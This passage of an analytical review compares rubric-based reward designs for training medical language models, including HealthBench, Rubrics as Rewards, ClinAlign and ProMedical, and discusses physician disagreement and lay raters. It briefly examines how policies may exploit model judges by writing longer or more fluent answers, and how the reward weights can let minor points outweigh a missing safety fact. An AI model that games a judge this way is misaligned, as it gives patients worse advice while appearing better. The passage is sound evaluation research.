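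HealthBench resembles the training because it also uses a model, GPT-4.1, to score answers against a rubric. A policy that learned to cover many checkable points would do well on both. The policy trained on physician-revised rubrics also rose from 13.2% to 55.3% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-v2, a general benchmark with automatic scoring. Lyu and colleagues take the broader gains as a sign that the policy got better at following instructions and organising its answers. It may also have learned to write fuller answers, which model judges often prefer. Having physicians blindly compare answers of similar length would help settle this. Training usually levelled off within 20 steps, so the results provide little evidence about longer optimization.

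### Rubrics with and without expert guidance

A second project comes closer to separating expert knowledge from the rubric format. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write rubrics, some from reference answers and some without them. Each item has a weight w, and a judge sets c to 1 if the answer meets the item and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

r = Σ(w · c) / Σw.

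The weights are 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. A rubric for the headache question might have four items: asking about sudden onset, fever or a stiff neck (essential), saying when to seek urgent care (important), explaining common types of headache (optional) and explaining how painkillers work (optional). Answer A meets only the optional items and scores 0.6/2.3, or 0.26. Answer B meets only the essential and important items and scores 1.7/2.3, or 0.74.

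In another version, which did better overall, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues used this version to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested the model on 1,000 others.

| What the judge used to rate answers in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
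| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A physician's rubric | 34.8% |
| A model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric that a model wrote without an expert source scored 8.1 points higher than the plain rating. Physicians' rubrics added another 2.8 points, and reference answers added 3.9. As with *ClinAlign*, most of the gain came without physicians writing or revising the rubric. The last two rows are too close to rank, because a very similar recipe scored 37.2% in another experiment in the paper.

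Expert material seems to work better as a standard for scoring than as text to imitate. When Gunjal and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on expert answers, it scored only 20.4%. Lyu and colleagues got a similar result in a pilot study that fine-tuned a model on 9,000 answers GPT-5.1 had written to satisfy HealthBench rubrics. Scores on the training questions rose from 41% to about 52%, but scores on new questions showed no lasting improvement.

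### A veto for unsafe answers

In a weighted average, enough minor points can make up for a dangerous omission. *ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by dividing each rubric into safety, proficiency and excellence, and comparing answers in that order. The answer with fewer safety violations wins. Proficiency, which covers accuracy and completeness, counts only if the answers tie on safety. Excellence, which covers extras such as empathy and coherence, counts only if they tie on both.

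For training, the team combined the three parts into one number:

reward = clip(S₁ + αS₂, 0, 1 + β) − λS₃.

S₁ is the proficiency score from 0 to 1, S₂ counts the excellence items the answer meets, and S₃ counts its safety violations. The clip function keeps the first part between 0 and 1 + β. Because λ is at least 1 + β, one violation brings the total to 0 or below. With β = 0.2 and λ = 1.2, an answer with full marks and one violation gets 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, the same as a safe answer that meets none of the other items.

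Gemini 3 Pro drafted the rubrics. Medical professionals corrected them in batches of 500, and the corrected rubrics became examples for the next batch. Experts eventually approved 96.4% of the drafts. GPT-4.1 then marked which rubric items each answer met, and its marks matched the experts' 93.2% of the time.

According to the paper's abstract, the trained policy improved overall accuracy by 22.3% and safety by 21.7%. These figures nearly match the differences between the scores of ProMedical's reward model and an untrained Qwen3-8B as judges (86.55 − 64.30 for overall accuracy and 87.39 − 65.64 for safety). They may therefore reflect better judging rather than better medical answers.

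Geng and colleagues also relabelled an existing medical preference dataset twice, once with their own method and once with that of *Rubrics as Rewards*, and trained a model on each set of labels. Accuracy was 81.9% with their labels and 79.0% with the *Rubrics as Rewards* labels, compared with 80.5% for the dataset's standard version. They report that their policy also scored higher on HealthBench and on their own benchmark than one trained with the *Rubrics as Rewards* method. Their benchmark may favour their policy because they built it with the same rubric pipeline, although licensed physicians checked all 795 samples.

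### Where lay or model preferences can return

A physician who reviews a model's draft reads the model's criteria first. In their study of nutrition and mathematics teaching, Szymanski and colleagues also had five language models write criteria. The models mostly restated the request or, once they had seen sample answers, described what those answers contained. None of their nutrition criteria called for follow-up questions, although the dietitians' criteria did. One model's criteria called for an explanation of the glycemic index, a term a dietitian wanted left out.

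The models only partly shared lay priorities. Before reading any answers, they wrote as many criteria about diet safety as the dietitians did and fewer about formatting than the lay users did. These were older models given minimal instructions, and GPT-5.1 may do better.

Showing the drafting model two finished answers can shift its criteria toward features those answers already have, as happened with experts, lay users and models in the study. If both answers about a drug omit a dangerous interaction, GPT-5.1 may leave it out of the rubric, and a physician who has only a minute to review the draft may not notice. GPT-5.1 also has to explain the physicians' choice. Clinicians' overall preferences are an imperfect guide to safety, so the draft may give medical reasons for a choice the physicians based on style.

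The grading model can also introduce preferences. Lyu and colleagues chose Qwen3-32B as the grader because it matched GPT-4.1's verdicts on 87.6% of rubric items. But GPT-4.1's verdicts don't always match those of physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites an F1 score of 0.709 for it, on an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect. Random grading errors partly cancel out across a rubric's items, but errors from favoring fluent answers in doubtful cases do not.

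To make grading easier, *ClinAlign* condenses rubrics into principles using prompts that require items a non-expert can check. A judge can easily see whether an answer mentions a stiff neck, but deciding whether its reassurance is justified for a particular patient takes clinical judgment. The principles are likely to omit standards that require such judgment.

An answer earns no reward for anything the rubric omits. Without the items on warning signs and urgent care, the headache rubric would give answer A a score of 1 and answer B a score of 0, even with a perfect judge. Models may be weakest at writing these items. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the "pitfall" items, which describe errors to avoid, the trained policy's score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect that the model-written pitfalls were too vague or irrelevant, because anticipating serious mistakes often takes human intuition and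 knowledge of the field. Physicians might therefore add most by listing dangerous errors themselves.

### Experts disagree and can't always explain their standards

People who rely on expert rubrics assume that experts know their own standards and broadly share them. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* questions both assumptions, though it studies business proposals, not medicine. Nine researchers and IT professionals scored proposals and later described their criteria in a questionnaire. The team then edited a small Llama model to imitate each expert. When the team added an expert's stated criteria to a description of their background, the model matched that expert's scores less often in seven of nine cases, by up to 13 points.

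Some of the experts' standards may therefore be hard to put into words. But the method may partly explain the result, because the experts wrote down their criteria after scoring and most work on model editing concerns changing facts. The model matched experts' scores far more often on technical validity (36%) than on innovativeness (4%). A rubric item about asking for warning signs is closer to a judgment of technical validity.

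The experts were not consistent over time either. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, though the rest changed by just one point. The reported percentages are all multiples of 12.5%, so they could come from as few as eight scores.

There is much more evidence on physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a HealthBench criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. They said "met" 77% of the time, so two physicians would agree by chance on about 65% of cases (0.77² + 0.23²). Most cases had two graders, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is roughly (0.775 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or 0.36. Physicians choosing between whole answers for *ClinAlign* reached a kappa of 0.47. The tasks differ, but a written criterion doesn't guarantee agreement.

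Removing unusually strict or lenient physicians would barely reduce disagreement, because differences between physicians explain only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Differences between criteria explain 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% comes from the particular case, each physician's reaction to it and chance. Criteria about asking for more context had the highest rate of disagreement, at 30%. Answer B's questions about the headache would fall under these criteria.

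Clearer questions would prevent some of the disagreement among physicians. When a question lacked context or had ambiguous wording, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as for a question without uncertainty. If physicians disagreed on 20% of clear questions, they would disagree on about 39% of unclear ones. Genuine medical ambiguity made no difference. But missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of the disagreement would remain.

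Rubrics are useful because they can show what experts disagree about. If three physicians split two to one between two answers about a headache, the vote doesn't show why. Separate verdicts on each rubric item might show that all three wanted advice on urgent care and differed only on whether to mention screen use. A developer could then reword the contested item, lower its weight or supply missing facts.

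Requiring consensus can hide disagreement among experts. Two physicians had to agree on each rubric for *ClinAlign*, so contested items may have disappeared before training. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their reliance on consensus limits the method where medical guidelines are unclear. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* recommends representing several expert views instead of one. A developer could keep a separate reward for each view, but would still have to decide how to combine the rewards.

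### What lay raters can judge

Patients are usually the ones who have to act on medical advice. The lay users interviewed by Szymanski and colleagues wanted foods within their budget, plain language and tips for putting a diet into practice. One asked for a clearer distinction between weight-loss and muscle-building diets. These requests are about more than taste, because accurate advice does little good if patients can't understand it or afford to follow it.

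Experts may not notice such problems. Szymanski and colleagues cite research in which experts overlooked some of their learners' needs when teaching. The principles in *ClinAlign* cover answers for non-professionals, but they are based on physicians' ideas of what patients need.

Lay raters would be most useful if developers asked them more than which answer they prefer. After reading an answer about a headache, they could say what they would do next and which symptoms would send them to hospital. If a rater likes the answer but can't name a single warning sign, the answer has a fault. But the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests that lay raters are poor judges of whether the advice is correct.

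### Dividing the criteria between raters

Szymanski and colleagues propose a staged design in which experts write criteria before they see any answers, so that the answers don't narrow their attention. The experts review the answers afterwards if there is enough money. Lay users judge clarity, layout and usability once they have answers to read. Language models handle general checks of whether an answer does what the user asked. The team based the proposal on the interviews and the models' criteria, and did not train a policy with it.

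The three-part score in *ProMedical* could fit this division. Physicians would write the safety and proficiency items, and lay raters would judge clarity and tone as part of excellence. Under the strict ranking rule, lay judgments would affect the ranking only when answers tied on safety and proficiency.

The reward used in training is less strict. Suppose α is 0.1 and β is 0.2. An answer with a proficiency of 0.8 and three excellence points gets 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, which is higher than the score of an answer with perfect proficiency and no excellence points. A developer would have to set α so low that all the excellence points together were worth less than one proficiency item to keep lay approval from outweighing a missing medical fact.

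Some criteria need both lay and expert judgment. A patient can say whether a warning about bleeding in the brain was frightening, and a physician can say whether the risk justified it. If the patient wants a softer warning and the physician doesn't, the developer has to decide whose judgment sets the reward.
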